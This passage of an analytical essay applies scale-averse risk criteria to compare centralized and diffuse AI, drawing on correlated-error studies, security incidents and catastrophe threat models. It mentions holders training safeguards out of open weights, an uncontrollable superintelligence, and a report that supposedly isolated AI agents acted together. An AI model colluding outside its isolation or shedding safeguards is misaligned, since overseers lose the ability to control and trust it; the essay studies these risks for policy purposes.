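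Someone who believes that deaths are worse in themselves when they happen together can choose an exponent above 1 without evidence about indirect harm. But they have to accept that the two sea rescues have unequal value, and their belief doesn't determine whether the exponent should be 1.1 or 2.

A regulator who gives large accidents extra weight because of their indirect harm can at least estimate how large the exponent should be. Suppose an accident with ten deaths has no indirect effects, while one with 1,000 deaths leads to another 500 deaths that the risk assessment missed. The larger accident should then count as 1,500 deaths, or 150 times the smaller one, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.09. To justify HSE's exponent of 1.4, the larger accident would have to cause about 5,300 uncounted deaths or equally bad harm, and an exponent of 2 would require 99,000.

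It isn't credible that an explosion at a chemical plant would cause 99,000 uncounted deaths. But if an accident destroyed a country's government and food supply, the indirect deaths could easily outnumber the direct ones, and after extinction there would be nobody left to recover. Even so, at that scale an exponent only slightly above 1 greatly increases the value placed on each life. The American judge Richard Posner estimated the benefit of preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, based on a population of 12 billion and a value of $28 million per life. He had inflated the value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, making it 3.5 times the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $8 million. An exponent of about 1.05 would produce the same premium, while an exponent of 1.4 would multiply the value of each life by more than 10,000.

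Dutch policy has not consistently weighted large accidents according to their indirect harm. Jongejan found that the limits for industrial plants gave extra weight to large death tolls, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defenses counted every death equally. A major flood can overwhelm emergency services and ruin a regional economy at least as easily as a chemical accident can, so indirect harm doesn't explain the difference.

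Scale aversion doesn't necessarily justify spending the most on the most catastrophic hazard. In Rheinberger and Treich's model, a society can spend money to reduce the losses from an accident. A catastrophe-averse planner spends more than a neutral one on the same hazard, but doesn't necessarily spend more when the hazard becomes more catastrophic, because that depends on how the planner's aversion changes as losses grow.

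Indirect harm, like the Danish agency's reasons for a steep line, supports a weight that changes with the size of the accident better than a single exponent for all sizes. If local hospitals could cope with an accident that killed 20 people, it would count the same as 20 accidents that killed one person each. The weight might rise most steeply at the size where a national government could no longer function.

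## Would centralized or diffuse AI fail on a larger scale?

If an accident that brings down a national government deserves extra weight, a regulator needs to know which kind of AI is more likely to cause one. Scale aversion favors diffuse AI only if its failures stay small and separate. If one person with a downloaded model could kill millions, or if a million independently run copies could fail on the same day, a scale-averse regulator might well prefer centralized AI.

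People who disagree about this mostly disagree about four things: how often failures will happen (frequency), how much harm a single failure will do (size), whether many systems will fail together (correlation), and whether anyone could stop the harm from spreading (containment).

### Single points of failure

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would make society more fragile. They use the term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licenses to build models, and bans on open weights.

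One reason to expect centralized AI to fail on a larger scale is that when many applications depend on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms of the 2000s, malicious programs that spread from one Windows computer to the next. A society that relies on restricting AI to a few developers also has few other defenses if someone leaks a model's weights, if the developer's methods for controlling the model fail, or if an adversary learns to train its own. And because only the developers' own researchers have deep access to the models, fewer people can find the flaws.

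In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on extraordinary government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could remove the chokepoint, and the damage would be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". On this view, restricting AI would lower the F-N curve for small accidents and raise it for large ones.

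The dam argument assumes that people neglect other defenses while the dam holds. They may well, but a government could also restrict AI and use the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan partly allow for this, since they expect the worst results where a government restricts AI and doesn't invest in anything else.

The comparison with Windows is a good argument against everybody using the same model, whoever controls it, but a weaker argument against centralization than it seems. The worms spread among computers that thousands of separate organizations owned and ran, and they were dangerous because those computers all used the same software. An open-weight model that a million people download creates the same weakness as a hosted model with a million customers. A government project that kept its model for internal use would avoid that weakness entirely, though it might create other dangers.

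Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They sort resilience measures into four groups and think three would help whatever AI turns out to be like. Those three include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and helping defenders adopt AI. The fourth includes promoting competition and releasing open models. They concede that the measures in this group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. A superintelligence that nobody could control might cause the largest accident of all, so their concession concerns the kind of accident that matters most to a scale-averse regulator.

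### Defectors and sovereigns

Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), defends decentralized AI but says it isn't automatically safe. He describes two ways AI could go very badly. In the "sovereign-tail", a single powerful owner of AI goes wrong. In the "defector-tail", one of many holders breaks away and uses a copy to do harm. A secretive corporate lab runs a high risk of the first. Releasing the weights of models that nobody can interpret creates a high risk of the second, because whoever holds the weights can train the safeguards away.

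Goertzel proposes a network that many people own and whose parts are worth little on their own. Participants would share a constantly updated model of the world and a marketplace of cooperating AI agents. Someone could copy the code, but the copy would be cut off from the network and fall behind. Goertzel is building such a system, called Hyperon, and acknowledges that he has a stake in the outcome.

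Goertzel also admits that this might not stop every defector. A terrorist group might still be able to design a bioweapon using a copy with a tenth of the network's general intelligence, then wait out the epidemic in a bunker. Defenders have to be good enough in every field because an attacker needs only a temporary lead in one, and even the fastest response cannot undo the release of a pathogen.

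Making copies useless outside the network also makes everyone inside it depend on one shared model. An error in that model could reach every participant at once, so the network could fail as a single system even if it has many owners. Goertzel expects thousands of independent observers to catch such errors, because Hyperon's reasoning is easier to inspect than that of today's language models. Easier inspection would be an advantage, but it is still a design goal.

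### What small failures can teach

Small failures can also teach people how to prevent large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. The crash led to new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. Internet worms similarly led to better patching, safer browsers and operating systems, and bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws.

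An F-N curve treats the frequency of each accident as fixed, so it leaves out what people learn from small accidents. Suppose a hidden flaw could one day cause a catastrophe, but first causes ten minor accidents a year. If each minor accident has a one in five chance of leading someone to fix the flaw, the flaw has about an 11% chance of surviving the year. A flaw that gives no warning stays until it causes the catastrophe. A regulator who expects people to learn from small accidents has a reason to tolerate them, even without being averse to scale.

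But the small accidents help prevent a large one only if they have the same cause. People can't learn how to stop an engineered virus from a thousand chatbots that give bad legal advice. Someone also has to notice the pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it contains only what journalists chose to cover. A company that hosts a model can see many failures in its own records, though it may not tell anyone. When thousands of organizations run their own copies, nobody can see all the failures.

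After a failure, the owner of a hosted model can correct it for every user at once, while each holder of a downloaded copy has to install the correction separately. So while diffuse AI might produce more varied lessons, it might also apply them more slowly. The argument about learning from small failures is strongest against a secret internal project, which has few users and few such failures, and much weaker against a hosted model with a billion users, which will have many.

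Governments don't always learn either. Kapoor and Narayanan call US policy on resilience underwhelming so far, even on measures that people with different views of AI agree on.

### One dangerous holder among many

The main argument for restricting AI doesn't require systems to fail together. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (helpful) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons weren't a black ball because they require materials that are hard to get. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

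Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or more than a billion people today. The world is vulnerable because governments can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, states can't reliably cooperate, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

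Bostrom's argument is about technology in general, but it would apply to diffuse AI if a capable model could guide one person through making a pandemic virus. Suppose each holder of such a model has a one in a billion chance per year of using it that way. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 100 million with ten holders and about 1 in 100 with ten million. In this example, diffuse AI makes a huge attack about a million times as likely, even though the holders act independently.

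Those figures are invented, and the size of the accident is also in dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and acquire practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can guard those steps, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the attacker has AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think similar defenses work for cyberattacks, and that automated tools for finding flaws have helped defenders in the past. They acknowledge that in the early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Those attacks were large, but the sites recovered. Bostrom's argument is strongest for harms that nobody can reverse, and even Goertzel largely agrees with him about those.

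Bostrom considered far more intrusive policing and stronger global governance as remedies, and conceded that total surveillance could serve a tyrant. More recent proposals would limit who holds the most capable AI. One is the joint project described earlier between the United States and its allies. Others would let many people use a powerful model but keep it on the developer's servers, under the developer's control.

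These proposals would reduce the number of people who could misuse a model unobserved. They would also make the remaining developer's mistakes more consequential, and its weights a more valuable target for thieves. In terms of the four disagreements, the positions come to this:

| Position | Frequency | Size | Correlation | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI spread and strengthen defenses | More small failures | Mostly small, if the defenses work | Low, if people use different models | Many defenders, who learn from each failure |
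| Link many owners in one network | Fewer attacks by breakaway copies | Small in most fields, possibly enormous in biology | High, if the shared model has a flaw | Participants inspect and correct the model together |
| Treat the world as vulnerable | Grows with the number of holders | Catastrophic, even from one person | Not needed for a catastrophe | Sometimes impossible, so prevention has to work |
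| Single project or hosted access | Less misuse, fewer developers to make mistakes | Very large if the developer itself fails | High among users of the same model | One owner can correct or shut down the model |

Nobody has reliable figures for most of this table. Researchers have measured correlation more than the rest, but only for wrong answers, not disasters.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

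If models from different companies fail on different tasks, they will rarely all fail at once. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

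Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Even if many developers build excellent models, those models might therefore be less varied than they look.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap. Still, firms that decide separately can exclude the same people.

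Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because a few are hard for every model and some wrong answers are easy for any model to choose. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed data from the same leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it turned slightly negative. Some clusters remained among the mostly open-weight models on the second leaderboard, and these seemed to reflect who had made the models and how.

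The adjustment can also hide real similarities. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it just look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, although they probably shared much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added models from other companies. For the first leaderboard, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were truly independent or so similar that the method couldn't detect the similarity.

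Two systems may fail together because they had similar training or because the task is too hard for any model. The cause makes little difference to the size of an accident. It matters more for policy, because encouraging more developers could make training less similar but wouldn't make a hard task easier.

Newer models still have errors in common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. To convert a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges,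 Hossain and colleagues use the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, that is 3/2.12, or about 1.4 judges. Adjusting for each item's difficulty, measured by how smaller models did on it, hardly changed the correlation among leading models on that test.

In the same experiment, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with one another, while pairs of one leading model and one small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. This suggests that mixing very different kinds of models would protect people better than using models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers may overstate diversity. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so including them would lead to many more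 ordinary mistakes.

Copies of one model add very little variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy. A thousand organizations that download the same open-weight model may make nearly the same errors, even if they are legally and commercially independent.

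Engineers sometimes protect against errors by running several versions of a program and using the majority's answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tried this with programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests independently, they should have about one failure in common. The real programs shared far more failures than this calculation predicts. Letting five versions vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent versions would have given. When all the versions came from one model, that share fell below 30%. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson found that human programmers also make correlated errors, so some of this correlation would remain however people divided up the work.

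*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that AI models' forecasting errors were highly correlated, but its measure of error can produce a high correlation by itself. Spiro asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors.

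At least one result is the reverse of the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, though it comes from only 62 questions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of eight weaker models all had correlations above 0.85 with one another.

These results suggest that diffuse AI is less safe than the number of developers and operators would imply, but not that it is worse than everyone using one model. Copies of a single model share all its flaws, so a correlation of 0.56 is still an improvement. Testers also give every model the same question, but outside a test, a shared flaw causes one large accident only if something triggers it in many places at once, such as an attacker or a sudden change in financial markets. Otherwise it causes many small accidents spread over months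 or years, which is the pattern supporters of diffuse AI expect.

Systems can also fail together by cooperating. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had acted together.

### Many operators, one component

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, including sites that use WordPress or Drupal, gave attackers a way to strike many independent organizations at once. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that, according to researchers at the security company Wiz, the flaws affected 70% of the internet. AI had helped to discover a group of flaws that included these two.

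PHP's developers released fixes on October 21, after details leaked before the planned announcement. Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws four days earlier. No central owner could update every server, so each operator had to update its own. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had installed.

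By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks. According to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet succeeded. Japanese banks went offline anyway. A flaw in a shared component can disrupt many organizations at once, even without a successful attack, if they all take precautions together.

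In late October there were some confirmed attacks, but no reports of mass exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes six successful attacks that one security company had seen and a separate campaign that another company traced to a Chinese group. That group found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them to 240 targets, and broke into 24. Two of those appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government.

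The attackers had to tailor their method to one kind of firewall. According to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), dozens of experts had said that most publicly available attack code worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. Differences between the systems running PHP therefore seem to have limited the damage, even though the flawed component was the same. Copies of an AI model might have less of this protection, since an input that fools one copy will often fool another with the same weights. Operators could restore some of it by giving their copies different instructions, tools and permissions.

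One episode does not show that shared components are safe. These flaws turned out to be hard to exploit, but the next ones may be easier. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

### How concentrated is AI now?

AI in 2026 is partly centralized and partly diffuse. A handful of companies develop the most capable models and keep the weights private, but anyone with suitable hardware can download models that are nearly as good. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay describes open-weight models as only months behind the most capable closed ones.

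If the gap stays this small, restricting access to closed models mainly delays the spread of dangerous capabilities. If a few companies had a model that could help one person in ten million cause a catastrophe, anyone could download an equally capable one some months later. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps paid access to capable closed ones. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument could agree that enforcement would require these measures and think them justified.

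Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A few extra months might be enough to repair the most important software, but hardly enough to build new defenses against a pandemic.

Development can also be concentrated even though the gap is small. If most people who run their own AI choose among a few open-weight models, they depend on a few developers about as much as customers of a hosted service do.

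## Which arrangement does a scale-averse criterion favor?

A worked comparison of the two arrangements has to use invented figures, and the ones here keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose diffuse AI causes ten accidents a year that kill ten people each, and centralized AI causes one accident in 10,000 years that kills a million. Both kill an average of 100 people a year. This example leaves out the everyday accidents that centralized AI would also cause and, for now, any chance that diffuse AI causes a catastrophe.

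### How much does the exponent matter?

The two arrangements tie on expected deaths, the measure that HSE came to prefer. An aversion exponent γ breaks the tie. Diffuse AI scores 10 × 10^γ, and centralized AI scores 0.0001 × 1,000,000^γ. Dividing the second score by the first gives

centralized / diffuse = 100,000^(γ − 1)

| Exponent γ | Diffuse AI's score | Centralized AI's score | Centralized over diffuse |
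|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 69 | 11 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 126 | 398 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 | 251 | 25,100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |

Centralized AI scores about six times better than diffuse AI with the exponent of 0.84 from Rheinberger's survey on road accidents, but 100 times worse with HSE's exponent of 1.4. Both results are guesswork because they extend the exponents to a million deaths.

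The last column also shows how far diffuse AI's accident rate could rise before it scored as badly as centralized AI. With an exponent of 1.4, the rate could rise from ten accidents a year to 1,000, killing 10,000 people a year. With an exponent of 2, it could rise to a million accidents a year, killing ten million people. A regulator using that exponent would consider ten million deaths every year no worse than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one million deaths. Over 10,000 years, the first would kill 100 billion people and the second, on average, one million.

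Hardly anyone would accept that trade. Rheinberger and Treich quote the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 observation that the public seems to accept a much greater total impact from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. "Much greater" might mean ten times greater, but it is unlikely to mean 100,000 times.

Indirect harm doesn't justify the exponent of 2 either. If the ten-death accidents have no indirect effects, a factor of 3.2 means that the million-death accident does further harm equal to about 2.2 million deaths. That is easy to imagine in a country whose hospitals and food supply have broken down. A factor of 100 requires further harm equal to 99 million deaths, which might happen if the accident set off a war or a famine. The exponent of 2 gives a factor of 100,000, which requires further harm equal to about 100 billion deaths, roughly twelve times the number of people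 alive. Someone could still defend it by holding that deaths are worse in themselves when they happen together, but they would have to think them far worse.

### What if diffuse AI can cause a catastrophe too?

Now give diffuse AI a yearly chance q of a million-death event of its own, on top of its ten small accidents. The event might come from one person who misuses a downloaded model or from a flaw that many copies share. It adds q × 1,000,000^γ to diffuse AI's score, so diffuse AI loses the comparison once q passes

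0.0001 − 10^(1 − 5γ)

The first term is the yearly chance of the centralized catastrophe. The second is the allowance that the small accidents use up. If diffuse AI's catastrophe would kill ten million people instead, the break-even chance is lower:

| Exponent γ | Break-even chance if the event kills a million | Break-even chance if it kills ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |
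| 1.1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 1.4 | 1 in 10,100 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

With an exponent of 1, the two arrangements start with equal scores, so even the slightest extra risk determines which is favored. With an exponent of 2, the small accidents contribute 1,000 to a score that has to reach 100 million, and eliminating them all would change the break-even chance by one part in 100,000. Under strong scale aversion, the choice therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of an extreme accident that has never happened, and the regulator could ignore the record of past accidents.

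A scale-averse regulator will also accept many more deaths to avoid the larger catastrophe. If q is 1 in 11,000, diffuse AI kills an average of 191 people a year and centralized AI kills 100, but the regulator still prefers diffuse AI with an exponent of either 1.4 or 2. The number of extra deaths it accepts can be much higher when diffuse AI's catastrophe is smaller. If that catastrophe would kill 100,000 people and the exponent is 2, the break-even chance is 1 in 100, and diffuse AI then kills an average of 1,100 people a year.

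The reverse happens when diffuse AI could cause the larger catastrophe. A 1 in a million yearly chance of an event that kills ten million people adds only ten expected deaths a year. With an exponent of 2, those ten deaths count as much as the entire centralized risk.

Either threshold could be easy to reach. If each holder of a dangerous model has a one in a billion chance per year of using it for mass murder, as in the earlier illustration, 100,000 holders are enough for a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 are enough for 1 in a million. A popular open-weight model has far more users than that, although the one in a billion figure is invented and most attackers would probably fail.

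### Can anyone tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million?

Two teams of analysts could put q at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, a common gap for rare accidents. They would then reach opposite verdicts for a million-death event with every exponent in the table greater than 1.

Doubt about whether diffuse AI can cause a catastrophe is enough to decide the comparison. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that diffuse AI can't cause a million-death accident, but thinks that if it can, the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000. The average chance is then 1 in 10,000, which is the break-even point for an exponent of 2, so the regulator has no reason to prefer diffuse AI. Bedford objected to the score because it reflects only this average.

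Asking the public would not help much. Prevaes (2023), in *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, a master's thesis at Delft, used choices about flooding to measure how people weigh losses and probabilities. Participants treated all probabilities below one in a hundred as largely the same, and seemed unable to distinguish one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. In the table, all the break-even chances for an exponent above 1 are below one in a hundred.

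The thesis also shows how misjudged probabilities can look like scale aversion. The participants grew less sensitive to losses as the losses got larger, which is the opposite of scale aversion, but they also overestimated small probabilities. When Prevaes recalculated the Dutch flood standards with these preferences and a higher value for each life, the optimal flood probabilities generally fell by a factor of about ten. The weighting of probabilities affected the result more than any other change. A regulator who saw only the stricter standards might conclude that the public is especially averse to large floods, when people were mostly overestimating the chance of unlikely floods.

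Rheinberger and Treich are less sure that the habit of inflating small probabilities matters for choices about lives. If people always did this, surveys should have found more scale aversion than they did. They suspect that other psychological factors outweigh it. They also doubt that people play safe when they don't know the odds. Experiments have found that people who face losses or unlikely events often prefer unknown odds to known ones.

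### How long is the tail?

The illustration so far has catastrophes of one or two sizes, but real ones could be of any size. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes one way that losses from AI could have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous losses are rare but not vanishingly rare. In this toy model, a quantity such as a system's computing power or the intensity of attacks on it fluctuates at random. The system does no damage while the quantity is below a threshold, but above it the system jumps to a different state, and the damage can be arbitrarily large. Perrier concludes that the chance of a loss bigger than y falls as a power of y, which statisticians call a Pareto tail.

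The model contains no estimates, and its derivation switches between two assumptions about damage. If the damage is greatest just past the threshold, a Pareto tail follows from almost any smooth distribution of the fluctuating quantity. If the damage instead grows with distance past the threshold, a Pareto tail follows only if that quantity already has a heavy tail. Nobody has shown that real AI systems fit either assumption. The model also describes a single system, so it gives no reason to expect a longer tail from centralized AI than from diffuse AI.

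Still, a Pareto tail would make a large exponent very hard to use. In another illustration, the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people falls as 1/N^1.5 from ten deaths upward. One analyst ends the curve at a million deaths, and another ends it at eight billion, roughly the whole human population. The second analyst's estimate of expected deaths is less than 1% higher. With an exponent of 1.4, the second analyst's score is about a quarter higher, and with an exponent of 2 it is about 90 times higher.

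The jump occurs because the score has no finite value without a cut-off whenever γ is at or above the tail exponent, here 1.5. The further the analyst extends the curve, the larger the score gets. Two analysts who agree about every accident up to a million deaths could therefore rank centralized and diffuse AI differently because they disagree about accidents that would kill most of humanity.

### One system or a hundred

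Diffuse AI may have a shorter tail if each system can do only part of the harm. The Dutch flood committee's rule, which adds three standard deviations to the expected deaths (E + 3σ), is a convenient way to measure how much this helps. For the two original arrangements, the rule gives about 195 for diffuse AI and 30,100 for centralized AI. The ratio is about 154, so in this case the rule penalizes centralized AI slightly more than an exponent of 1.4 would.

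We can divide the centralized system into 100 parts. Each part can kill 10,000 people and has the same 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of failing that the whole had. Expected deaths are still 100 a year, but how much the number varies from year to year depends on whether the parts fail together.

Let N be the deaths if everything fails, m the number of parts and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two parts. One part has a variance of (N/m)² × p(1 − p). The total variance consists of m such terms, one for each part, plus m(m − 1) terms that are ρ times as large, one for each ordered pair of parts. Adding them up gives

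σ² = N²p(1 − p) × [1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ]

The expression before the bracket is the variance of the undivided system, so the bracket is the share of that variance that remains after the split. With 100 independent parts, the share is 0.01 and the standard deviation falls to a tenth of its original value, but if the parts have a correlation of 0.1, the share is 0.109 and the standard deviation falls only to about a third.

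| Illustration | E | 3σ | E + 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, failing 1 year in 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 30,100 |
| 100 independent parts, each failing 1 year in 10,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| The same 100 parts with a correlation of 0.1 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 100 independent parts, each failing 1 year in 100 | 10,000 | 29,850 | 39,850 |

The committee's limit for an activity like driving would be 100, which none of these systems meets. The scores serve here only to rank the systems.

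Splitting the system helps on any scale-averse measure, as long as the parts are no less reliable. Rheinberger and Treich formalize the choice between one accident with N deaths and N accidents with one death each by comparing a single random event multiplied by N with the sum of N independent events. The single event is always more catastrophic. Correlation reduces the advantage of splitting but can't reverse it, because the bracketed term never exceeds 1.

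As the number of parts grows, the bracket approaches ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million parts would score about 9,600, hardly better than a hundred. If the parts' failures were as correlated as the errors of the three leading models in the previous section (0.56), 100 parts would score about 22,600. That figure is also only an illustration, since the correlation comes from wrong answers on a test, not from disasters.

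A correlation of 0.1 is very high for rare events. With that correlation, two parts would both fail in the same year about once in 100,000 years, compared with about once in 100 million years if they were independent. Once one part has failed, each of the others has about a one in ten chance of failing in the same year.

The standard deviation also does not show how the parts fail together. Suppose the 100 parts form ten groups of ten, and each group always fails as a whole. Or suppose the parts fail independently except for one shared flaw that makes all 100 fail about once in 110,000 years. In both cases the average correlation is about 0.09 and E + 3σ is about 9,600, but the failure of one group can kill only 100,000 people, while the shared flaw can kill a million.

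Scale-averse regulators could disagree about which arrangement is worse. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a more catastrophic distribution always has a larger variance, though the reverse isn't always true. The two distributions here have the same average and variance, so neither is more catastrophic by Rheinberger and Treich's definition. A regulator with an exponent of 1.4 would choose the shared flaw, which scores 5,900 against 10,000 for the groups, while one with an exponent of 3 would choose the groups.

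The comparison so far assumes that each part is as reliable as the single system. A hundred smaller organizations might well be less careful than one rich developer, although they might also be less tempting targets. If each independent part fails 100 times as often, the criterion favors centralized AI, because the expected deaths from diffuse AI rise from 100 a year to 10,000 (last row of the table). The two standard deviations are almost equal, because the hundredfold rise in failures cancels the reduction from splitting.

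Under this rule, independent parts could fail about 63 times as often as the single system before the regulator would prefer to centralize. At that point, their failures would kill about 6,300 people a year on average, compared with 100 for the single system. If the parts' failures had a correlation of 0.1, the break-even point would be about nine times the single system's failure rate.

### What counts as one installation?

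A regulator who sets a limit for each installation has to decide where one installation ends and the next begins, and with a slope of 2, that decision can matter more than any engineering change.

Under the limit C/N², a system that would kill N people may fail with a frequency of at most C/N², so its expected deaths can't exceed C/N a year. Divide it into m units that each kill N/m. Each unit may now fail m² times as often, and its expected deaths may reach Cm/N. All the units together may kill Cm²/N a year on average, or m² times as many people as the single system. With the Dutch line of 0.001/N² and the million-death system, the figures are:

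| Illustration | Permitted frequency for each unit | Permitted expected deaths per year in total |
|---|---|---|
| One system that can kill a million | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 units that can kill 10,000 each, all under the same line | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| The same 100 units, with the line divided by 100 | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁷ |

No analyst could estimate frequencies this low, so only the ratios matter here. Applying the same line to every unit raises the permitted deaths 10,000-fold. The formula TU Delft gives for turning the national rule into a local one avoids part of this increase by dividing C by the number of independent installations. The permitted deaths then rise only m-fold, or 100-fold in the example.

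That remaining increase is deliberate, because the divided line holds the national standard deviation constant, and independent units can cause more deaths on average without making the yearly toll more variable. A regulator who wanted no increase could use a slope of 1 and divide the line by the number of units, which keeps the total permitted deaths the same however many units there are.

The criterion allows more risk than intended if the units are only nominally separate. Suppose that all 100 run copies of one model and a flaw makes them fail together. The regulator meant to allow a million-death accident at most once in 10¹⁵ years, but has allowed one 100 times as often with the divided line and 10,000 times as often with the undivided one. This is the "salami slicing" that O'Donnell mentions, except that the risk is split among companies instead of planning applications.

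The variance formula suggests a correction. To hold the national standard deviation constant when the units' failures have a correlation of ρ, the regulator should divide the line by

m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

That is m for independent units, as in the TU Delft formula, and m² for units that always fail together, which cancels the whole advantage of splitting. With 100 units and a correlation of 0.1 it is 1,090, and the permitted deaths rise about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. Those 100 units are also equivalent to about nine independent ones by the formula that Hossain and colleagues used to count independent judges. The apparent question of definition therefore depends largely on how often units fail together.

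The fence around a chemical plant usually defines the unit to which a risk criterion applies. For AI, the unit could be the developer, the model, each running copy, or the organization that runs it. A hospital might run its own copy of an open-weight model on rented servers, alongside software that most other hospitals also use. Its system could fail at the same time as every other copy of the model, every other customer of the server company, or every other user of the software. No single choice of unit would group the hospital correctly for all three hazards. The regulator would do better to estimate the accidents that each shared component could cause and plot them all on one curve for the whole country.

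A national curve would also account for total risk. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix (2022), in *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source*, observe that limits on single sites don't cap the total societal risk from hazardous industry, because nothing limits the number of sites. They aren't very worried by this, since in practice they expect risk to grow more from people moving close to existing plants than from new plants. That is reasonable for chemical plants, which are expensive and slow to build. But anyone can copy a model's weights in hours at little cost, so the number of units could grow much faster than any regulator could revise the line.

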